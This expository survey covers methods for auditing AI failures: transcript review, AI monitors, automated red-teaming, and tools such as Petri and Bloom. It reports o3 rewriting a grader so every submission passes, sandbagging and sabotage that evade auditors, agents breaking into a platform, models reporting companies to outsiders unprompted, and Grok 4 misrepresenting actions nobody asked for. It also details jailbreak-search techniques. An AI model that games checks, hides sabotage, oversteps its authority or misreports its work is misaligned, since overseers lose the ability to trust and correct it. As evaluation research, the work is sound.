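AutoFA makes this kind of check easier to repeat. A coding agent reads the records, proposes a recurring cause and writes a small program to find more cases, which developers can rerun on the next version of the model. NVIDIA tried this on 4,110 failures of its own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. PyTorchKR reports that 31 of AutoFA's failure types met NVIDIA's quality criteria, against one from an agent that wrote its detectors in a single pass. NVIDIA chose the data and the judge, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. According to Barlark, a judge that reviewed individual cases found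 the flagged behaviour in 78 to 90% of AutoFA's, compared with 60 to 69% of the simpler agent's. With all four benchmarks pooled, both scored 75%.

The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. One CharXiv question asks which line on a graph stays above the others. Nemotron's written reasoning contains the correct observation that the blue line overtakes the yellow one and that no line stays on top. It then adds that benchmark questions usually expect a line, and the model answers "yellow" in all three attempts. Defaulting to the type of answer common on benchmarks explained 21% of the failures on CharXiv and 26% on BabyVision, another visual benchmark. Under an existing set of categories, 89% of the BabyVision failures had been classified as misreading the picture. A developer who relied on that classification would have trained the model on more pictures, whereas the chart example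 suggests training it to answer "none" when that is correct. NVIDIA suspects, but has not shown, that its training data rarely had "none" as a correct answer.

A second case comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks. The model GLM-5.3 had to add a feature for changing one character of a string, and the instructions did not cover negative positions. It applied a rule from another part of the code that forbids them. Later it wrote a test that contradicted this rule, then deleted the test as incorrect. The benchmark's hidden test checked the same behaviour as the deleted one. Adding rules that were not in the instructions caused 9 of the model's 35 failures, and Kimi K3, another company's model, added the same rule on the same task. The best argument for manual viewing, whether a person or a model reads first, is that it finds failures like this one, which people would be unlikely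 to think of searching for.

### Reading long transcripts

A person can read a digit in a second, but an agent's transcript may run to dozens of pages, and an evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, went through 6,390 transcripts from its own tests. It found refusals and faulty tools as well as distinctive model failures. An evaluator who sees only the final score can easily mistake refusals or faulty tools for a lack of ability, which would give false reassurance in a test for dangerous skills.

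*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to turn such reading into a list of failures, in this case those of agents that do scientific research. The team wrote 100 tasks, mostly from published papers whose results they withheld, and ran eight combinations of model and software on each. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps. Without a checklist, experts read complete runs, including the code, logs and data files, and wrote down whatever went wrong. They grouped and split their notes until further reading produced no new kinds of failure, and ended with 45 patterns. Three of the experts then labelled the same 50 runs, discussed their disagreements and revised the categories. After five rounds of this, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85.

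Reading all 800 runs this closely was too expensive, so an AI judge did the rest. The judge, which could open the files and run the code, found 80.7% of the failure patterns that the experts had marked, and 85.4% of the patterns it reported were right. A model that saw only the transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5%, and 70.2% of those it reported were right. Access to the files mattered because many of the failures leave no trace in the agent's final report. For instance, an agent may describe a method that its logs show it never ran.

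These figures probably overstate the judge's performance somewhat, because the experts had used the same 50 test runs to refine the categories. Fei and colleagues also have less confidence in the patterns that involve an agent's judgement than in those that leave physical evidence, such as code that contradicts the report. Some patterns may also remain undiscovered, even though the readers stopped finding new ones. Even if the reading had been perfect, a pattern that appeared in none of the 800 runs could still occur in about 0.4% of similar ones. The judge misses a fifth of the failures it has categories for, and it presumably misses a larger share of those it has none for.

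### Catching misbehaviour without drowning in false alarms

An auditor may ask whether an agent did something it shouldn't have, rather than what went wrong in a run. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) to test how well such behavior can be detected. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, some showing reward hacking (cheating to get a high score without doing the task) or sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the model can). METR scored its AI monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

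Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models and asked what such scores would mean in practice. When the auditors were allowed to wrongly flag 5% of good runs, the strongest ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Some of the reward hacking was blatant. OpenAI's o3, for example, was asked to write a program for a contest problem but instead changed the grader's scoring function so that every submission would pass. It explained the trick in its reasoning, and every auditor, like the human reviewers, classified this as reward hacking. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging artificially, by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning, so the 80% may not hold for a model that sandbags of its own accord.

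OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary that appears to describe the same study, reports that GPT-5 had the best detection rate for reward hacking, at 98%. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of runs involved misbehaviour. The ratio gets worse as misbehaviour becomes rarer, for the reason given in the section on theoretical limits.

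Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't good enough where nearly every case must come to light, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second half of this needs a condition. Let q be the share of runs flagged, s the share of bad runs the auditor catches and f its false-alarm rate. Then q = sp + f(1 − p), and solving for the prevalence gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

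With s = 98%, f = 5% and a true prevalence of 3%, the auditor flags 7.8% of runs, and the formula recovers the 3% only if the researcher knows f. If the researcher believes f is 4%, the estimate rises to 4%, and if the researcher believes it is 6%, the estimate falls to 2%. An error of that size may be tolerable for behaviour that occurs in several runs out of a hundred, but for behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs, an error of one percentage point in f is a thousand times larger than the prevalence being estimated.

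The false-alarm rate f is also hard to measure, because some of the labels are again wrong. METR's dataset has 8,229 runs that are presumed good, meaning that nobody reviewed them by hand, and METR expects about 6% of these labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong. A 5% false-alarm rate on the same runs would produce about 410 flags. If a test treats all the runs as good, some of the flags it counts as false alarms will be bad runs that the human labelling missed, and in principle all of them could be. Checking a sample of the flags by hand would settle this, as it did for the digits.

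Auditors can do better on narrow tasks. *hacktrace* (2026) studies shortcuts in programming exercises, such as printing the expected outputs instead of computing them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a small general-purpose model given only a description of the shortcuts caught 68% of them, while a detector trained to find them caught 98%. The general-purpose model recognised hard-coded answers very well but often missed tampering with the test file.

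They do much worse when the misbehaviour resembles ordinary incompetence. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave auditors 90 minutes with the complete record of a research project and asked how likely it was that the AI had sabotaged it. At one threshold, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. At a lower threshold, they flagged 82% and 73%. A sabotaged project was therefore at best about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, compared with roughly 20 times for reward hacking in Hall and Thompson's test. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of flagged projects would be sabotaged. More time seemed to help a little, with AUROC rising from 0.51 after half an hour to 0.59 after an hour and a half, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include no improvement.

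An auditor can also score well at detecting failures without reading the examples. Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied programs that read a coding agent's work in progress and predict whether it will fail. These programs reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed the same task reached 0.92. After accounting for task difficulty and model ability, Assunção found that the programs gained nothing measurable from reading the run. Tests of an auditor should therefore use good and bad runs from the same tasks and models, because otherwise the auditor may score well by recognising the task.

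In August 2026, METR had to rely on AI readers for a real investigation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. Hall and Thompson report that the small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that its AI analysts might have made undetected errors, and that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol might also favour OpenAI, which made it. *How good are slop vestigators* tested a similar possibility by giving AI investigators the raw logs. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from inside an AI company, even when the researchers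 rewrote the logs to point to Anthropic. This suggests a general reluctance to draw that conclusion more than favouritism towards OpenAI.

Even a perfect reader of single transcripts would miss some failures. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, point to misuse campaigns and covert sabotage that become visible only when someone compares many transcripts. For example, if a person splits a harmful project into fifty innocent-looking requests, a judge can correctly pass each of the fifty transcripts. Giving an AI agent the whole collection to explore does not solve the problem, because this approach breaks down as the collection grows.

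## Experiments with adversarial search

Manual viewing depends on inputs that somebody has already collected, while adversarial search creates new ones. It needs an objective that scores how badly the target model does on an input, a way of changing one input into another, and a rule for when to stop. Written as a formula, the search tries to

maximise s(m(x)) over all x in X,

where m(x) is the target model's output on the input x, s is the score, and X is the set of inputs the inspector is willing to consider.

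Each choice affects what the result means. If X includes every possible arrangement of pixels, the search may well return a pattern that no camera would produce. If the score comes from a judge, the search finds whatever the judge scores highly, which may not be a failure. A search that stops at the first failure yields only one example, even if there are many others.

### From altered pixels to natural inputs

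Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label l. In practice they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is low when the classifier confidently answers l, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The changes were often too small for people to see, and many of the altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately. Such images are called adversarial examples.

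Images made by changing pixels directly rarely turn up outside an attack, so Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) used a generator instead in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers (the latent code) into an image. A second network found the code for a given photograph. The search then tried codes further and further from it until the generator produced an image that the classifier labelled differently. Every candidate looks about as natural as the generator's other images, but the method doesn't measure how often similar images would turn up in use.

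*TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) borrowed a technique from software testing called fuzzing. A fuzzer makes random changes to a program's inputs and keeps those that make the program run code it has not run before. A neural network runs nearly the same code on every input, so TensorFuzz instead keeps an input if the network's internal activations are far from any it has recorded. The researchers used it to find numerical errors and inputs on which a network disagreed with its own compressed copy, both of which a program can check for without a human judge. Later searches of language models also needed to favor cases unlike those already found.

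### Using one language model to test another

A language model can write questions that a person might ask, which makes it a convenient source of test inputs. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to test a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A "red" model writes a question, the chatbot replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is offensive.

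At first they had the red model continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions generated this way, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Next they added earlier questions to the prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's score for the reply and T is 0.1. A question whose reply scored 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0. They also trained the red model on questions that had drawn offensive replies. Finally, they tried reinforcement learning, which shifts the red model towards questions that receive higher rewards, with the reward depending on the classifier's score.

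When the red model was trained with reinforcement learning, more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had converged on one theme that worked. For an audit, these thousands of failures are therefore closer to a single finding.

Fewer of the automated questions were themselves offensive: at most 19% after reinforcement learning and 2.3% in the plain list, compared with 36% of those that paid human testers had written for an earlier study. This was an advantage because ordinary users will run into a chatbot's insults if innocent questions provoke them, and the human testers were mostly not looking for that problem. Perez and colleagues could also look for particular failures by changing the request, and found that the chatbot sometimes gave out real people's and hospitals' phone numbers as its own.

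### Why reinforcement learning repeats itself

In this kind of search the red model usually maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language:

E[R] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the red model's distribution over questions, π₀ is the distribution of the language model it started from, KL measures how far π is from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π gives each question x a probability proportional to π₀(x) · e^(R(x)/β).

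Suppose two questions are equally common in ordinary language and earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the higher-reward question becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.02, it becomes about 150 times as likely. A weak penalty therefore concentrates the search on a few high-reward questions, while a strong one keeps the red model writing ordinary questions that seldom cause a failure.

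Training can make the collapse worse than the formula implies. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) points out that once the red model has a few questions that work, training reinforces those. Nothing in the objective rewards it for finding another that works just as well.

The method adds a reward for novelty. It compares each new prompt with all earlier ones, by shared word sequences and by embedding similarity, and gives a higher reward to prompts that are less similar. The reward for a repeated prompt keeps shrinking, so the red model shifts to different prompts. The method also rewards randomness.

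Hong and colleagues ran each method three times with a small red model of 137 million parameters. When the target model had to continue film reviews, their method elicited toxic text about as often as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more varied prompts. When the target model had to follow instructions, their method elicited toxic text more often and also produced more varied prompts. They also tested simpler remedies. Sampling the red model's words more randomly added some variety, but far less than the novelty reward, and a stronger penalty increased variety but reduced the number of failures found.

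They then turned the method on LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies, which had a toxicity rate of 0% in official tests. The search found 196 prompts that led to replies the classifier labeled toxic. But the four replies they chose to print are hard to take as toxic. One tells the user that becoming a doctor is unrealistic because the user is a language model, and the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. Another, at 51%, denies that college football is a real activity. Only a remark that a Chinese cook has no personal life comes close to an insult. Four examples are too few to show how many of the 196 are false positives, but if the search had found many clearly toxic replies, they would presumably have printed some.

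### Filling a grid of failures

Another way to prevent collapse is to decide in advance which kinds of failure the search has to cover. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach, called quality-diversity search, to language models. It used a grid with ten categories of risk, such as self-harm, on one axis and ten styles of attack, such as role play, on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

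In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, then its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original, which happens about 24% of the time. Otherwise, the target model replies to the new prompt, and a judge compares this reply with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the more unsafe reply in that cell. An attack that works for one kind of crime can often be adapted to another, and the search was less effective when it didn't reuse earlier prompts.

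After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Without the similarity filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. Because the categories overlap, small variations on one good attack can fill the whole grid. Even with the filter, the search can't find kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in the categories.

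The prompts were also less effective on models they weren't developed against. Their success rate halved on average, with large differences between pairs of models. Prompts developed against Mistral worked on Llama 2-chat 1% of the time, while prompts developed against Llama 2-chat worked on Mistral 64% of the time. An auditor who tests a safer model with a published collection of attacks may therefore learn very little about it.

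Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the adversarial prompts they had found. The success rate of 300 other prompts, from separate runs, fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached a success rate of 39%. Testing the retrained model only on prompts from the old search would have made the problem look almost completely solved.

### Investigator agents

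Each search described so far targets one score and has to start again for a new behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which involved the non-profit research lab Transluce, instead describes a single investigator model trained to handle many behaviours. Given a reply y, the investigator has to write a prompt x that will make the target model produce y.

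Getting a reply to a given prompt is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given reply. The researchers therefore ran many ordinary prompts through the target model, recorded the replies, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. This taught the investigator to write prompts about the right subject. The researchers then had it write several prompts for each reply and trained it to prefer whichever made the reply more probable.

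The investigator collapsed as well. Some versions learned mostly to ask the target model to repeat the desired text, which works but reveals almost nothing. In response, the researchers trained a series of investigators, each with the reward

log p(y|x) − λ log q(x|y),

where p(y|x) is the target model's probability of giving the reply, q(x|y) is the average probability that earlier investigators would write this prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After the penalty had made repetition unprofitable, the next investigator learned to open with a topic or summary that led naturally to the desired text.

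The investigator starts with a behaviour chosen in advance and described in words. It finds a reply that fits the description, then a prompt that produces the reply. Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate against Llama-3.1 8B on a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 98% against the much larger Llama-3.3 70B. The method drew false statements from the target 85% of the time, and strange behaviours taken from a psychology manual more than 80% of the time.

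This kind of search is mathematically related to generative sampling. If the reward in the earlier formula, π₀(x) · e^(R(x)/β), is log p(y|x) and β is 1, the formula becomes π₀(x) · p(y|x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the reply. An investigator trained to this optimum would produce prompts in proportion to how likely each is to have led to the behaviour, which is what generative sampling aims for. Lowering β shifts the investigator back towards the prompts that elicit the behaviour most reliably. Li and colleagues describe their procedure as approximating the distribution of prompts given the reply. An important limit is that π₀ comes from the probabilities the target model assigns to text, and real users may write quite differently.

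Very rare behaviours are also hard to search for. If one prompt produces a behaviour once in a million tries and another once in 100,000, a few hundred samples of each will almost certainly contain no examples, so the search has no basis for choosing the better prompt. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce describes sampling replies from a separate model to get a smoother reward. The resulting score, called the propensity bound, is a mathematical lower bound. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it bounds how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion written in ordinary language, and Transluce used it to train agents that write realistic prompts. Because it is a lower bound, it can prove that a behaviour is at least this common on a given prompt, but not that the behaviour is rare.

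### Testing whether a failure comes back

A list of failures does not show what caused them, so Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, test a proposed cause by building new tasks around it. They started from 14 benchmark tasks that agents had failed, in subjects ranging from spreadsheets to law. Their system turns a task into a new test with its own working environment, instructions, checking program and reference solution. When an agent fails the test, a language model proposes what the agent did wrong, at which point, under what condition, and what it should have done.

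Suppose an agent analyses a table correctly but stops before saving the report. The system then creates "sibling" tasks that still require the agent to deliver a file after a calculation but change the rest, for example by replacing the table with a database. If the agent again stops without saving, this supports the explanation that the shared requirement triggers the error. The researchers call an error a behaviour of the agent if there are at least three sibling tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them.

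The experiments covered 22 combinations of models and harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent) and produced 1,244 failures and, from these, 536 descriptions of shared errors. Some agents planned a necessary action but never took it. Others handed a customer over to a human and skipped the remaining steps. Two people judged whether 30 of the descriptions fit their failures. They accepted 90% of these descriptions and rejected 83.3% of similar ones that belonged to other failures.

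The explanations did much worse on the sibling tests. Of the 94 with at least three sibling tasks, 48 described an error that recurred in none of them, 26 described one that recurred in some, and only 20 met the standard for a behaviour of the agent. A plausible account of a single failure was wrong, or at least too general, about half the time. A few of the 48 errors may have been missed by chance, because an error that appears in a third of sibling tasks will be absent from all three about 30% of the time. Even so, this result is a good reason to distrust any audit that explains a failure from one transcript.

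Huang and colleagues also had to discard most of their 1,451 attempts at generating a test. Automatic checks rejected 349, for example because the reference solution failed or a model could pass by doing nothing. A reviewing model then rejected 638 of the rest. The most common fault, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let a model pass without doing the intended work. The faulty questions and graders found in published benchmarks are evidently just as common when a model writes the tests, and a search can produce them far more quickly.

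### Petri

Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic released in October 2025, needs much less preparation. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a paragraph that describes a situation to investigate. One built-in seed tests whether the target model will flatter a user in a manic episode. The auditor model uses the seed to invent the user, write the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and start the conversation.

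The auditor writes the user's messages to the target model and, if the scenario needs an email account or a company database, invents the tools and their results. When the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. In the original version, it could also prefill the target's reply by writing the beginning and letting the target continue. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, a conversation runs for up to 30 turns by default. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, such as deception or flattery, and cites the messages that support each score.

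Rollback makes Petri better at discovering behaviours but worse at measuring how often they occur. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a behaviour, an auditor that makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of producing it at least once.

In the pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed scenarios on 14 leading models. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, slightly below GPT-5. Anthropic made the tool, the scenarios and the lowest-scoring model, and it acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating about being tested complicates the comparison. It also said that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases.

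The pilot's most interesting result was that several models, working as agents in invented companies, found evidence of wrongdoing in the files and tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic then varied the scenario to find out why, which made the finding useful to developers. Among the seven models in this follow-up, removing the instruction to act independently reduced the behaviour most, and making the company's leaders innocent also reduced it. Some models tried to expose companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may be following a familiar story pattern more than weighing the harm.

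### Making Petri's tests more realistic

The scenarios Petri invents can contain clues that let the model recognize it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) distinguishes clues that are inherent to the scenario from clues that come from careless staging. For example, a test of how a model handles secret information has to include some, but a user who talks unrealistically or evidence of fraud in the first file the model opens is avoidable.

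The new version added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's turns and triggers a rewrite of any that seem implausible. The researchers also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation. Together, these changes roughly halved how often Claude models mentioned being tested. It is unknown whether they reduced unstated suspicions by as much.

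As a side effect of greater realism, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they no longer noticed the opportunity among the routine material around it. This could easily be mistaken for better behaviour, so an auditor has to check the transcripts to learn whether a model noticed the opportunity and chose not to act.

Petri 2.0 also added 70 seeds, with scenarios such as collusion between several agents. Two different auditors each ran every target model through 181 seeds, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts per model. Using judges from different companies reduces the risk that one judge's bias decides the ranking, but not the risk from mistakes they share. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for often taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

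In May 2026, version 3.0 came out and development moved to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic said the move was for independence, since competitors will always be suspicious of results from a tool owned by one AI company. The new version separates the auditor from the target, so users can change either one. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside a real agent product, such as Claude Code, with the product's own system prompt and tools. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the tools' results are still invented. When the target asks to read a file, Dish intercepts the request and the auditor writes the contents. Dish also lets the auditor rewrite details that would otherwise contradict the scenario, such as the working directory. An observant enough target could still notice an inconsistency between two invented files.

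According to Meridian Labs' documentation, Petri's realism filter is off by default, so runs with the standard settings lack one of the two measures that made version 2.0 more convincing.

### Bloom

Bloom starts with one named behaviour and writes the scenarios itself. A model first reads the researcher's description and any example transcripts, and works out what the behaviour involves and how it might arise. It then devises scenarios, each with a user, a system prompt and a setting. An agent plays these out with the target model. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including carrying out sabotage when instructed and encouraging a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and say this took only a few days.

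Bloom doesn't roll conversations back, so its rates are easier to interpret than Petri's. But its agent is still trying to cause a failure, which most users are not. Each conversation ends when the agent draws out the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

The researchers compared several possible judges' scores with their own on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical ranking). The comparison may favor Claude somewhat, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the errors of Claude models. GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores on repeated readings.

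Results also depend on which model devises the scenarios. When asked for questions about politics, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. In a study of whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably with how much reasoning the evaluating model did. A Bloom ranking is reasonable evidence of a difference between models if it holds under several settings, since a ranking from a single configuration may reflect that configuration.

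Bloom has since become part of Petri. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a version that writes the seed instructions and scoring dimensions from a description of the behaviour, then passes them to Petri's auditor and judge.

### Possible failures and common ones

The main objection to adversarial search is that it proves a failure possible without showing that it is common. In Perez and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the red model's ordinary questions and to over 40% of the questions the red model wrote after reinforcement learning. The chatbot and the classifier were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the search. Anthropic acknowledges that Petri 2.0's absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly produce a behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary".

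Search can also exploit the judge's mistakes. If a classifier mistakes confused but polite replies for toxic ones, random testing will produce these mistakes only as often as the model gives such replies. A search rewarded for them will learn to produce more, as seems to have happened with LLaMA2-7b-chat. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they searched for prompts that would make models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The automatic judge counted every prompt as a success against all four models. Human experts put the success rate at 94% and 92% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones, so the judge had both exaggerated the danger and hidden a difference between the models.

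There are partial defences against an unreliable judge. Samvelyan and colleagues have the judge compare two replies instead of scoring them, partly because a search can reach the maximum score and then have no way to improve further. They also measure success with classifiers other than the judge that decides which prompts to keep. Perez and colleagues recommend treating the output of an unreliable classifier as a list of candidates for people or other classifiers to check. This is practical for a hundred prompts, so auditors have little reason to skip it.

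Defenders of adversarial search reply that some failures matter however rare they are. Anthropic gives the example of an attack that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in real use, when a single success could be catastrophic. If a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, its developer needs to know, even if only one conversation in a billion would get there by chance. Attackers also search for such failures deliberately, so for this purpose adversarial search resembles real use more closely than random sampling would.

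This reply is convincing for severe failures that somebody would want to cause. It is less reassuring when a search finds nothing, because a failed search, unlike a random test that finds no failures, puts no upper bound on the failure rate. The reply is also weak for failures such as flattery. Almost any model will flatter a user once if pushed hard enough, and the harm depends on how often it flatters people who weren't pushing.

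## Experiments with sampling from a generative model

Generative sampling looks for failures while accounting for how likely each input is. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that will only operate in New York City. A search for its worst behaviour might find that it swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. Its developers would learn more from a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards the car, because that will happen far more often.

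### How Bayes-TrEx chooses its samples

Bayes-TrEx applies this idea to image classifiers. The inspector specifies a prediction, such as an even split between two classes, and the method tries to draw inputs from

P(x | f(x) = p) ∝ P(x) · P(f(x) = p | x).

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives for input x, p is the list the inspector wants to see, and P(x) is the probability of x under the input distribution. The last factor is 1 if the two lists match and 0 if they don't. The formula therefore keeps only the matching inputs, and common ones turn up more often than rare ones.

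The standard tool for sampling from such a formula is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step the program proposes a small change to the current input. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change that makes the input more probable under the formula, and if a change makes the input a third as probable, it accepts a third of the time. In the long run the walk visits each input in proportion to its probability. The program only compares pairs of inputs, so it doesn't have to calculate the total probability of all the matching ones. That total is the prevalence, so the samples show what matching inputs look like but not how common they are as a group.

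The walk fails when the inspector asks for an exact prediction. Confidence varies continuously, so almost no input gets exactly 0.5 for each of two classes. Nearly every input the program tries therefore has probability zero, and comparing these probabilities gives the walk no direction.

Booth and colleagues therefore accept near matches. They add imaginary Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.05 to the classifier's confidence, and ask for inputs whose noisy confidence hits the target. If the target is a confidence of 1 in some class, an input with actual confidence c gets the weight

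exp(−(1 − c)² / (2σ²)).

An input at 0.95 has a weight of about 0.61, one at 0.90 has 0.14, and one at 0.80 has 0.0003. The weight can now guide the walk toward higher values, since going from 0.80 to 0.85 multiplies it by 33. The method multiplies this weight by the input's plausibility. An image at 0.80 can therefore still be sampled, but it would have to be about 1,800 times as plausible as an image at 0.95 to appear equally often.

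Booth and colleagues set two conditions for an even split between two classes. The difference between the two classes' probabilities should be 0, and the smaller probability should exceed every other class's by 0.5, which is only possible if both are 0.5.

Booth and colleagues let the walk change a latent code, five numbers that a generator turns into an image, rather than the pixels themselves. A small MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and nearly every combination of pixel values looks like static. The experiments used two kinds of trained generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns by compressing images and rebuilding them, while the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In both, the codes follow a bell-curve distribution, so the program can easily calculate how plausible each one is. For the CLEVR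 scenes, the generator is the rendering program, and the walk changes properties such as an object's position or colour.

With the neural generators, the program can calculate which changes to the code will raise the weight, so it can take longer steps in better directions. It can't do this with the CLEVR renderer, so it has to propose changes to CLEVR scenes without this information.

### Turning confident answers into failures

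A classifier's confident predictions are usually right. When Booth and colleagues sampled confident examples of each clothing class and each digit, the samples they published contained no misclassifications. To find failures, they removed a class from the generator. For example, if the generator can't draw cubes, every scene in which the classifier confidently predicts a cube is a failure, and nobody has to label it.

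For CLEVR this guarantee is exact, because the program places no cubes. It is weaker for handwriting. A generator trained on every digit except 4 may still produce an image that most people would read as a 4, especially if its training data included some 4s mislabelled as 9s. Booth and colleagues describe failures in which the classifier labelled stretched 9s as 4s, but a person might also read some of these as 4s. The very thin 8s that it classified as 1s are more convincing failures.

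This method produced the scene mentioned earlier, in which a single cylinder accounted for nearly all of the classifier's confidence in a nonexistent sphere. In a second scene, which had three cylinders and two spheres, the classifier was 93.5% confident that there was one cube. Deleting the most influential object, a red metal cylinder, reduced that confidence only to 29.0%.

For digits, the method found confident mistakes for all ten classes, with average confidence between 0.95 and 0.99. It also worked for nine of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, though the average confidence for pullovers was only 0.89. Most of these mistakes were between similar items such as sneakers and ankle boots, but the classifier also misclassified some chunky shoes as bags.

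The walk found no confident mistakes for the tenth class, trousers. The shape of the weight suggests that this was a sampling failure, though the classifier may simply never mistake anything else for trousers. Raising the classifier's confidence in "trousers" from one in a million to one in ten thousand increases the weight by only 4%, so a walk that starts among images the classifier firmly rejects gets almost no help in finding the ones it would mistake for trousers.

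The two-cylinder search, which ended at an average confidence of 0.545, is just as hard to interpret. A scene at that confidence has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸, so the walk would almost certainly have moved to a confident mistake if it had come across one. Either such mistakes practically don't exist, or the standard 500 samples were too few to reach them. The four CLEVR searches also did worse the rarer the mistake was in the test set. Average confidence was 0.97 for one cylinder, the most common mistake there, then 0.93 for one cube, 0.84 for one sphere and 0.55 for two cylinders, which never occurred. Four searches are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds generally, the method is weakest on the rare failures that an inspector would most want it to find.

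### Ambiguous images and the choice of generator

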